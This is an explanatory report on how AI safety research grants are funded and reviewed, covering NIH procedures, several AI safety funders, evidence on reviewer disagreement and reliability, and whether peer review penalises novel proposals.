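# Grant programmes for AI safety research: funding unconventional proposals and scoring them when reviewers disagree

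## How research grants are reviewed and who funds AI safety research

A research grant is money that a government agency, charitable foundation or company gives a researcher for a project whose outcome nobody yet knows. Most funders choose among applicants by peer review, in which other researchers judge the written proposals and the funder uses their judgements to decide. AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It gets much of its money in roughly this way, but from far fewer funders than medicine has, and under looser rules.

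### One proposal at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a federal agency of 27 institutes and centres that pays for biomedical research. It has a budget of $47.5 billion and awards more than 80% of its funds as grants, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). It publishes its review procedure in detail, so it is a convenient standard example.

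A funder first publishes a call, which states what it wants to fund and how it will judge applications, and researchers respond with proposals. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the agency then reviews proposals. Each proposal goes to a panel of scientists, at least three of whom read it closely and write critiques. Each of these reviewers also gives a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 for the project's likely overall impact. The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of its proposals. After the discussion, every member votes, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the votes.

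According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases (NIAID), panel members score proposals privately in whole numbers, though they can see the assigned reviewers' scores as they do so. The average is rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a final score of 13. Some proposals also get a percentile, which ranks them against other applications.

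An average score doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Ten votes of 3 produce a final score of 30, and so do six votes of 1 and four votes of 6. In the first case, all ten reviewers think the proposal is good. In the second, six think it could hardly be better and four would not fund it.

In its orientation slides, NIH (2025) asks reviewers to consider how important the research is, whether the method is rigorous and feasible, and whether the team has the expertise and resources for it. The importance score caps the overall score, and weaknesses in method or team can lower it from there. So a proposal with an untried method can lose points on feasibility but has little to gain there. To counter this, NIH tells reviewers "Don't be risk averse", asks them to weigh experimental risk against the potential for major advances, and describes the aim of discussion as "clarity, not consensus".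 These instructions are weak evidence of what panels actually do.

In the textbook procedure, the funder's last step is to rank proposals by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. The point where it stops is the funding line, which NIH calls a payline. In practice, according to *Implementing a Unified NIH Funding Strategy* (NIH, 2025), only around half of NIH's institutes, centres and offices used paylines, and those sometimes skipped a proposal inside the line or funded one outside it.

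Since the January 2026 round, NIH institutes have not been allowed to use paylines. *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they now choose which proposals to fund. After the peer review panel, an advisory council reviews the proposal, and programme staff draw up a funding plan. The institute's director then makes the final choice, weighing scientific merit alongside factors such as career stage, geographic balance and the institute's other commitments. At a webinar that NIH (2026) summarised, Ray Jacobson, who heads its Center for Scientific Review, said he did not expect the peer review process to change.

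NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) records 62,592 applications for research project grants and 8,161 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 18.5% the year before. NIH attributes the fall to more applications and fewer awards, partly because it paid more grants several years in advance. With so few awards, a tenth of a point in the average score could decide whether a proposal is funded under a strict payline, and NIH concedes that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". In August 2026 it proposed to stop releasing final scores. Staff and applicants would learn only whether a proposal fell in the top quarter, in the second quarter or in the half that the panel did not discuss.

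The volume of proposals has also changed the review process. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30–35% of their proposals, and the middle third can still win funding without being discussed. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), an NIH reviewer describes checking which proposals from one panel had received awards and finding that some with unremarkable scores had won while very good ones had not. This is one person's recollection, and the reviewer never saw the final scores. Offices outside NIH can also block awards. WXXI News quotes Jennifer Troyer, a former official at NIH's genome institute, who said that awards she had signed were stopped after the health department, the budget office or the White House flagged them.

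Most studies of NIH review predate the current system and describe one in which the averaged score carried more weight.

### Risk of failure and risk of harm

Grant-makers use the word "risk" for two things that call for opposite treatment. One is the chance that a project will fail, losing the funder its money and the researchers their time. The other is the chance that it will do harm, leaving the world worse off than if nobody had funded it.

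In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) distinguishes grants that fail from grants that do harm. It practises "hits-based giving", which means accepting a high risk of failure where success would be valuable enough. The fund compares this to a venture capital firm backing many start-ups for the sake of a few winners, but notes that an investor's worst result is usually a return of zero, whereas a bad grant can be actively harmful. It worries about work that speeds up AI progress, leaving less time for precautions, and about "safety-washing", which is work that makes a dangerous system appear safe.

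Suppose a hypothetical project has a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 and a 95% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is 5. A funder who makes many grants does better with such projects than with equally expensive ones that would certainly produce 3. If the project also had a 5% chance of doing damage worth −100, and a 90% chance of producing nothing, its expected value would be zero, even though its chance of success would be the same. A funder who makes many grants can tolerate frequent failures because the successes make up for them, but funding more projects doesn't undo the damage one has done.

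NIH also separates the risk of failure from the risk of harm. Its reviewers judge the chance of failure under feasibility, and harm under additional criteria covering human subjects, animals and biohazards. Concerns about any of these can worsen the overall score. But such harms mostly arise during the experiment, and a reviewer can check the safety protocol. The harms that concern the ARM Fund come later, from what other people do with the results, so a reviewer can't assess them from a protocol in the application. "High-risk research" normally means research that will probably fail, while the chance of harm is called downside risk.

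### What makes AI safety proposals hard to judge

AI safety reviewers have less common ground than reviewers in an established science, who can disagree about a proposal and still agree on what a good experiment looks like. When Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited technical research in 2025, it warned in its *Request for Proposals* that perhaps none of the approaches then under discussion would be enough to align superintelligent systems, that is, to make AI far more capable than people act as its developers intend. If a leading funder doubts that any existing approach is enough, a reviewer has weak grounds for marking a proposal down because it departs from those approaches. But that doubt doesn't help the reviewer tell a good departure from a bad one.

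Success is also hard to observe. Open Philanthropy wanted techniques that would hold up as AI grows far beyond human abilities, which nobody can test on present systems. It also asked for ways to estimate misbehaviour too rare for random sampling to find. A method could pass every available test and fail on a later model. If no disaster follows, it will be hard to tell whether the method prevented one. AI safety funders have much less evidence to draw on than biomedical funders, whose measures are also imperfect. When NIH reconsidered its scores, its working group could consult research on whether scores predict scientific outcomes.

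AI safety funders are also short of people who can judge the work. Open Philanthropy said that its list of research areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew and was not a list of the most important ones. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also makes grants, explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because its capacity to evaluate is limited. NIH, by contrast, had panels to read the more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round in September 2026, though it had to cut the discussion short.

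Nomination can help an unconventional proposal because one expert's enthusiasm may be enough to get it considered, with no panel averaging scores at that stage. But a researcher whom no nominating expert has noticed cannot apply. FAR.AI makes these grants from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it. It has said it plans to open public calls, but it has published no scoring rule for choosing among the nominees.

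### How the main funders decide

The ARM Fund describes its scoring unusually precisely. One fund manager, called the principal investigator, writes an assessment of the proposal's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. (At NIH, "principal investigator" means the applicant.) The other managers may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers check points outside the managers' expertise, particularly charity law, and almost every approved application passes this check.

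This threshold is a fixed point on the scale, whereas an NIH percentile depends on how competing applications score. In principle, every proposal in a strong batch could clear it, and none in a weak one. Averaging still hides disagreement between reviewers. If three managers give +5 and a fourth gives −5, the result is 2.5, at the lower edge of the threshold. If one manager gives +5 and three give +1, the result is 2 and the proposal fails. Later scorers also read the lead manager's verdict before giving their own, so the scores probably agree more than independent ones would.

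Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered much more money and was much less formal. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. If staff were interested, they asked for a fuller plan and a budget. They might then decide on a small grant after a short video call, while larger grants needed more discussion. The call contains no scoring scale and no rule for handling disagreement between evaluators.

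Open Philanthropy's call listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three others as topics with a high bar. It encouraged applicants with more than one interest to avoid those three. One of them was "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which meant entirely new research agendas. So Open Philanthropy accepted unconventional proposals but steered applicants away from writing them. It may have had a good reason, since new agendas probably attract many weak applications and take a long time to evaluate. But 300 words is not much room to explain an idea that is new to the evaluator. The funder has kept issuing calls under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline of 25 January 2026.

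The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with companies, charities and other governments' agencies. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money went to about 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

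The AI Security Institute publishes its assessment criteria in *How to apply*. Assessors ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. Innovation means going beyond incremental improvement, and feasibility means clear objectives and a realistic plan. These two criteria can easily conflict, and the institute gives no weights or numerical scale to show which should take priority. The timetable allowed one week to screen the first-stage applications. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help them. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment.

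Each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria, which could matter a good deal for unusual work. A proposal that doesn't interest one funder may suit another, and that advantage would be lost if the coalition had to agree on a single average score. The advantage is theoretical for now, because the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The government's February announcement had promised a second round. The institute expects to run other academic grants.

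The AI Safety Fund is smaller and discloses less about its methods. AI companies and philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has managed it since the original administrator announced its own closure in June 2025. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. They were chosen from over 100 proposals, a success rate below 11% and a little lower than NIH's. The forum calls the review "rigorous" but gives no criteria or scores. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which leaves little room for speculative ones.

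Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* also offered funding, with up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, and a deadline of 17 May 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, lets individual recommenders direct parts of its budget.

There are fewer independent sources of funding than there are programmes. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have all supported both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. FAR.AI gives out Open Philanthropy's money and is also one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees. Each programme has its own reviewers, so programmes that share funders may still judge proposals differently. But the reviewers come from a small field, and a researcher whose idea seems strange to that field may have fewer chances after a rejection than one would expect from the number of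 funders.

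## How far reviewers disagree and what their disagreement tells a funder

A researcher whose idea one funder rejects can apply to another. How much that helps depends on how often two groups of reviewers reach different verdicts on the same work. Conference organisers and one research foundation have measured this by having two groups judge the same submissions separately.

### Two committees judging the same work

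The evidence closest to AI safety comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown* that the 2021 committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, compared with 37.5% for random choice.

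These rates look moderate mainly because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, so about half the conference programme depended on which committee read the paper. If the committees had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 77%, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers.

The committees agreed even less about the very best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three, which is barely better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depended on how many people a paper would interest, but they still conclude that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary. This is a concern for selective AI safety funders such as the AI Safety Fund, which accepted fewer than 11% of its proposals.

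Afterwards the organisers showed the senior committee members both sets of reviews and asked what had happened. They got feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did the respondent think the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an error, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. A funder therefore can't take a unanimous panel as proof that another panel would agree.

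Conferences rarely have a second committee review the same papers, because of the extra reviewing. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead used public scores for 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025 to estimate that a second committee would change 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend over the years. This may be too low, because Huang's model predicted 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per paper and withdrawn papers left out, and the actual figure was 26.6%. Huang also found that, of two papers with the same average score, the one with more widely spread scores was very slightly less likely to be accepted. This suggests that the people making the final decisions didn't see disagreement as a sign of promise.

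Reviewers of conference papers judge finished work, whereas reviewers of grant proposals have to forecast. For proposals, the best comparison comes from the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder. In 2024 it tried distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, alongside its usual panel, and promised to fund the choices of both. According to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, by Stafford, Butters and colleagues, the panel chose 11 of the 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences, the applicants chose 10, and three proposals were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about 0.8 proposals on average.

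Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) report in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* that nine of the applicants' 10 choices were on the panel's shortlist and eight reached its final discussion. So the two groups disagreed mainly about which of the good proposals were best.

Distributed review could appeal to AI safety funders, who are short of people able to judge the work. In the trial, applicants spent a median total of 12.33 hours reviewing each proposal, compared with between 45 minutes and four hours under the panel, and they finished in six weeks instead of 13 or 14. But applicants are also competitors, and one could mark down a rival. The foundation guarded against this by discarding outlying scores, which is sensible but could also discard the one very high score that an unconventional proposal gets. It is also hard to find a suitable reviewer for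 a topic on which only one applicant works. *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford's commentary on the trial, raises this problem for broad calls, and a new AI safety research agenda could easily have the same difficulty.

### Reliability and the number of reviewers

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers, from how a particular reviewer reacts to a particular proposal, and from chance. A reliability of 1 means a proposal's score doesn't depend on who reviews it, and 0 means the scores contain no consistent information about the proposals. Researchers usually measure it with the intraclass correlation and call anything above 0.75 "good".

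Averaging several reviews makes the score more reliable because independent errors partly cancel. If one review has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the average of *k* reviews:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the preprint *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues analysed scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 proposals originally submitted to NIH, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimated that the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.2. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.077 for a single review. The formula gives 0.5 for the average of 12 reviews, which matches the preprint's own estimate. Reaching 0.75 would take 36 reviewers.

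*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat higher reliability at four Norwegian funders, using a database of 134,991 reviews. The table compares its results with those for the NIH proposals. The NIH figures for a single review and for the number of reviews needed come from the formula.

| Funder | Reliability of one review | Usual number of reviews | Reliability of their average | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
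|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (48 proposals) | 0.08 | 3 | 0.20 | 36 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

Suppose a funder supports the top tenth of proposals by average score, and both the quality of proposals and the errors in scores follow a bell curve. At a reliability of 0.2, about 29% of the funded proposals would actually belong in the top tenth by quality, compared with 10% if the funder drew lots. The share rises to about 47% at a reliability of 0.5 and 64% at 0.75.

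"Really belong" here refers to the score a proposal would get if the funder could average an unlimited number of similar reviewers. If the whole field undervalues an idea, adding reviewers will make its score more reliable but still too low. Reliability can also be high because reviewers are judging something easy. Forscher and colleagues found that, of NIH's scoring criteria, reviewers agreed most on the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they can count publications and past grants. They agreed much less on significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of even 0.5. An AI safety fund could raise its reliability by giving more weight to track records, but that would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

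The most quoted result on NIH review is even less encouraging. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the agency's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides about the same project, gives agreement figures on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but different panels settled on different scores, and agreement between panels was −0.05.

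However, Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had eventually funded every one of these applications, some straight away and others after revision. Reviewers were therefore trying to separate good proposals from excellent ones. *When zero may not be zero*, which uses data on the complete range of submissions to NIH and to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, shows that reliability estimates from such a narrow range will often be zero even when reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. The 48 proposals that Forscher and colleagues studied had the same history, so their figure of 0.2 is probably too low for a full pool of applicants. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications to a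 European research programme.

Reviewers seem able to screen out weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same pattern in pairs of reviewers, who agreed on whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases when it was poor, but in only 33–35% when it was among the best. Part of that gap comes from the scoring scale, three-quarters of which counted as "unfundable".

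### Language models as extra reviewers

An AI safety fund is unlikely to find 12 qualified people to read each proposal. A language model could supply extra scores at little cost, and reviewers already use them informally. Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially modified 10.6% of the text in reviews for ICLR 2024.

The Spearman–Brown formula applies only if reviewers make independent errors. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25, so that an average of three human reviews has a reliability of 0.5. Adding three more human reviewers would raise it to 0.67. Adding one score from a language model that is exactly as good as one human reviewer would raise it to 0.57. But if the funder runs the model three times, and it makes the same mistakes each time, counting all three scores equally brings the reliability back down to 0.5, the same as with the three human reviews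 alone.

Real models vary somewhat between runs, so the loss would usually be smaller. But if the human reviewers drafted their reviews with the same model, they would share some of its errors, and the gain from even one extra score would shrink. Before relying on a model, a funder can have it score old proposals that several people reviewed independently, then check whether the model's errors resemble the reviewers' errors or repeat across similar proposals.

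Errors shared across funders would matter most for unconventional work. If a model tends to give low scores to ideas that don't resemble published research, it will do so at every funder that uses it. A researcher who might have found one sympathetic reader among several funders would then be rejected by all of them.

### What may lie behind one split score

Suppose four managers at an AI safety fund score a proposal for a new mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals. On the ARM Fund's scale of −5 to +5, they give it +5, +4, −1 and −2. The average is 1.5, too low for the ARM Fund to approve the grant. The fund can see from the spread among the scores, or dissensus, that its managers disagree, but not what they disagree about.

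Some of the spread may be noise, meaning that the same manager would have given a different score on another day. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of mock NIH applications. When the summary described an outstanding proposal, 55% gave the same overall score, compared with only 30% when it described a risky method. Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored their summaries again. Their overall scores for the outstanding proposal were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.61 between the first and second rounds. The correlation was zero for the proposal with the risky method, which only 26 people rescored, but 0.62 for a proposal with both a risky method and a risky applicant. These results are too erratic to be strong evidence, but a fund could easily test its own managers' consistency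 by asking them to rescore a few proposals some weeks later without looking up their first scores.

Another possibility is that the two low scorers are harsh with everyone. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer in Pier and colleagues' study was consistent in turning a given number of weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed from one another in how they did so. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions. But Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement at the Norwegian funders by only about 1.5%. Most funds have far fewer reviewers than that study covered, and in a group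 of four, one unusually harsh manager could matter much more. The fund can check by comparing each score with that manager's average across all proposals.

The managers may disagree because they know different things. One may have spotted a mathematical error that the others missed, as happened with some of the NeurIPS papers. The remedy is to share the objection and ask for new scores. If the disagreement was about a fact, it should mostly disappear.

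Better-informed reviewers do not necessarily agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement among specialists. They suggest that specialists notice more points on which informed people can differ, though funders may also send specialists the hardest cases. A fund also cannot simply defer to whoever knows most about an unconventional topic, since that person may be its leading advocate.

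The managers may also disagree about how likely the project is to succeed. One might put the chance of a usable theory at 20% and another at 1%, perhaps because they rely on different kinds of evidence. The first has worked through the argument and believes it, while the second doesn't trust such judgements and looks at whether the applicant has done useful work before. A fund can only see this disagreement if it asks for the estimates separately from the score.

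New information about a project may not resolve a disagreement about values. Suppose an applicant wants a salary well above what the fund normally pays. One manager asks only whether the likely results justify the money, while another thinks the salary would be unfair to earlier grantees who accepted less. They could agree on every fact about the research and still give scores several points apart. The fund should set a general policy on pay, since otherwise the answer will depend on which managers read each application. Managers may also disagree about how much possible harm to accept in return for a possible benefit.

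The last cause, and the one most specific to AI safety, is that the managers may have different pictures of how AI becomes dangerous. Two managers might both give a theory of goals a 20% chance of success but disagree about what success would be worth. One who expects disaster to come from systems that develop their own goals could regard the theory as essential, while one who expects people to misuse obedient systems could regard it as useless even if it succeeds. Reviewers who disagree about a cancer treatment at least agree that patients' survival will show whether it works, but AI safety reviewers may have no such common test. The problem is probably worse where a grant is supposed to reduce risk by a long and indirect route, as with outreach or forecasting.

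A fund can find out whether a split in scores comes from different views of the danger by asking each manager two further questions: "If the project achieved everything it promises, how much would that reduce the danger?" and "What would have to be true about AI for that answer to change?" If the high and low scorers answer the first question differently, more discussion of the applicant's methods is unlikely to help, because the split has little to do with this applicant. It will probably recur with every proposal that depends on the same view of the danger.

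This checking takes time, so a small fund could check only some proposals. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues, 2011) offers a simple statistical method, based on the intraclass correlation, for identifying proposals whose reviewers disagree enough to need discussion. A fund interested in unconventional work could start with those that at least one manager scored very highly. Managers would need to score independently at first, which the ARM Fund's procedure doesn't guarantee.

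Knowing why reviewers disagree will not remove most of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues think that clearer criteria, structured forms and more time per review would each help a little. They also cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, which found no clear evidence that any method works. Stafford is more hopeful about training, because funders give reviewers so little of it and such vague instructions. He guesses that reviewers in the Volkswagen trial were applying different standards, and reports that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking of those proposals. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, though, reliability keeps rising as reviewers are added, provided the proposals differ at all. But if reviewers want different things, their average score approaches a blend of standards that may not match any reviewer's view.

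### Whether disputed proposals turn out better

Some people think funders should seek out disagreement. They argue that a safe, incremental project rarely upsets anyone, whereas a project that could transform a field will probably attract both enthusiasts and sceptics. *Peer review for science funding*, a literature review by Tartari and Kolympiris, cites a proposal by Linton (2016) to prioritise the projects that evaluators disagree about most.

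Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested whether disagreement among reviewers predicts a project's success. They believed theirs was the first study to do so with real data. They studied 227 funded biomedical applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed between 1999 and 2006, typically with ten reviewers each. They counted the citations to all publications from each project and adjusted the counts for field and year. They compared these totals with the average score and with two measures of disagreement, the standard deviation of the scores and the gap between the best and worst.

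Applications with better average scores went on to earn more citations, and those with the best scores earned about twice the norm. Neither measure of disagreement made any difference to citations. Barnett and colleagues also saw no sign that results varied more among disputed applications, and if anything they varied slightly less. A wider spread might have made disputed projects worth backing if it had included more great successes as well as more failures.

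This is reasonable evidence against adding a bonus for reviewer disagreement to every proposal's score. It is much weaker evidence about proposals that one reviewer loves and the others don't. Applications generally needed a good average to win funding, so the disagreement in the sample came mostly from reviewers who disliked what the rest of the panel admired. The standard deviation correlated at 0.80 with the worst score an application received and at only 0.05 with the best. An application that one reviewer loved and nine doubted would have had a poor average, so it would not have been funded and would have had no publications to count.

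Another weakness is that outcomes were measured by citations, and a third of the projects had none. Citations would probably be an even worse measure in AI safety, because researchers who share a reviewer's view of how AI becomes dangerous will tend to cite the work that reviewer liked.

Barnett and colleagues suspect that the reason for a disagreement matters more than its size. Reviewers who disagree about methods may have found a flaw that would make the project's results invalid. If they disagree about how much the project's goals matter, a lone enthusiast could turn out to be right, and the return could be high. The standard deviation of the scores could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a funder would have to record the reasons for the disagreement when it makes the decision, before anyone knows how the project turned out.

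## Whether ordinary review turns away unconventional proposals

People who argue for reserving money for unconventional research usually believe that ordinary review rejects too much of it. To test that belief, researchers need a way to identify unconventional proposals that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions of them. Most studies measure novelty, usually by looking for combinations of topics or references that nobody has published before.

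### How researchers measure novelty

The standard tool for measuring novelty in biomedicine is Medical Subject Headings, a vocabulary of more than 29,000 terms maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. Professional indexers attach about 12 of these terms to each paper. If a proposal pairs two terms that no earlier paper has paired, researchers count the pair as new.

Another method uses the journals that a paper cites. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) look for pairs of journals that no earlier paper has cited together. Each new pair scores 1 minus the similarity of the two journals, which depends on what other papers cite alongside them. Two heart journals might have a similarity of 0.9, so a new pairing of them would score only 0.1. A heart journal and a journal on auctions might have a similarity of 0.05, so that pair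 would score 0.95. Veugelers and her co-authors call a paper highly novel if it scores in the top 1% for its field and year.

Newer methods measure novelty from a paper's text. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes software that searches titles and abstracts for words and phrases that have never appeared before. It picked out Nobel Prize-winning papers better than citation-based measures did.

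All of these measures miss some unconventional work. A proposal can use ordinary keywords while rejecting an assumption that its whole field shares. Novelty is also different from risk of failure. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of the claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. That claim contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the experiment to test it was fairly simple. Still, novelty and risk often go together. Highly novel papers are more likely than others to be highly cited, and also more likely to be among the least cited.

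### Individual scores and panel meetings

The best evidence on individual reviewers comes from an experiment at Harvard Medical School. In *Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 research ideas to 142 academic evaluators. Each evaluator scored 15 ideas, for a total of 2,130 scores, or about 14 per idea. Because the assignment was random, harsh evaluators were as likely to get conventional ideas as novel ones.

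Evaluators gave moderately novel ideas better scores than either highly novel ideas or ideas with little novelty, according to Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’*.

The highly novel ideas may have been worse. Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the penalty remained after controlling for quality, though no control can fully capture the quality of an untried idea. Doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty. Boudreau and his co-authors think the evaluators misunderstood ideas that lay beyond what they knew. That is plausible, but the evaluators saw short descriptions of ideas in endocrinology, the study of hormones, without detailed project plans. Fuller proposals might have prevented some of the misunderstanding.

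Evidence from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, suggests that novel proposals are disadvantaged at the panel meeting rather than in individual scoring. The working paper *Selecting for novelty* (Feliciani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten years of proposals to the foundation, where reviewers score each proposal independently before a panel meets to recommend winners. Franzoni and Veugelers report that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call.

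Out of every 1,000 novel proposals, 15 to 20 missed out on a grant that similar conventional ones would have won. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals on average, so novelty lowered a proposal's chances by roughly 7–9%. Who happens to be on the panel matters much more. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one rejected about half of those the other accepted. But the penalty for novelty applies to every application, while bad luck with a panel can even out over several.

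The Harvard and Novo Nordisk results don't necessarily conflict. The Harvard evaluators mainly penalised the most novel ideas, and comparing all novel proposals with all conventional ones could hide that penalty. The foundation's reviewers may also have understood the proposals better than the Harvard evaluators understood short ideas.

A panel could penalise novelty without any member disliking it. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite work by Lane and colleagues (2022) suggesting that reviewers lower their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raise them after seeing higher ones. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 8 out of 10 and two give it 4. After seeing one another's scores, the first two lower theirs by two points and the other two raise theirs by one, so the average falls from 6 to 5.5. A proposal that all four scored at 6 would stay at 6. If novel proposals divide reviewers more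 often than conventional ones, their scores will fall more in such meetings, even if both start with the same average.

This explanation fits the Novo Nordisk result but has not been proven in that case. Panel members may also have found real flaws that individual reviewers missed. To distinguish between these explanations, a funder would need to know what the panel said about each proposal and whether its criticisms were right.

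### A funder founded to take risks

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 with the motto "high risk/high gain". Between 2007 and 2013 it had a budget of about €7.7 billion and funded roughly 4,400 of 43,000 applications. Its grants were large and lasted five years, and it told its panels to look for ground-breaking work. The ERC is therefore a good test of whether instructions and generous grants are enough to protect novel research.

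Veugelers and colleagues examined about 8,700 applications from those years. They had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they used each applicant's papers from the previous five years as a guide. About 14% of applicants had published at least one highly novel paper, and about 27% had published at least one highly cited paper, meaning one in the top 1% of its field and year.

The table shows what their estimates imply for otherwise identical applicants if those with neither kind of paper had a 10% chance of funding.

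| Applicant's papers in the previous five years | Implied chance of funding |
|---|---|
| At least one highly novel, none highly cited | 7% |
| Neither | 10% |
| At least one of each | 15% |
| At least one highly cited, none highly novel | 20% |

Applicants with a highly novel paper did worse than applicants with comparable records and no such paper, whether or not they also had a highly cited paper. Their overall success rate was still about the same as everyone else's, because they were more likely to have highly cited papers, which the panels strongly favoured.

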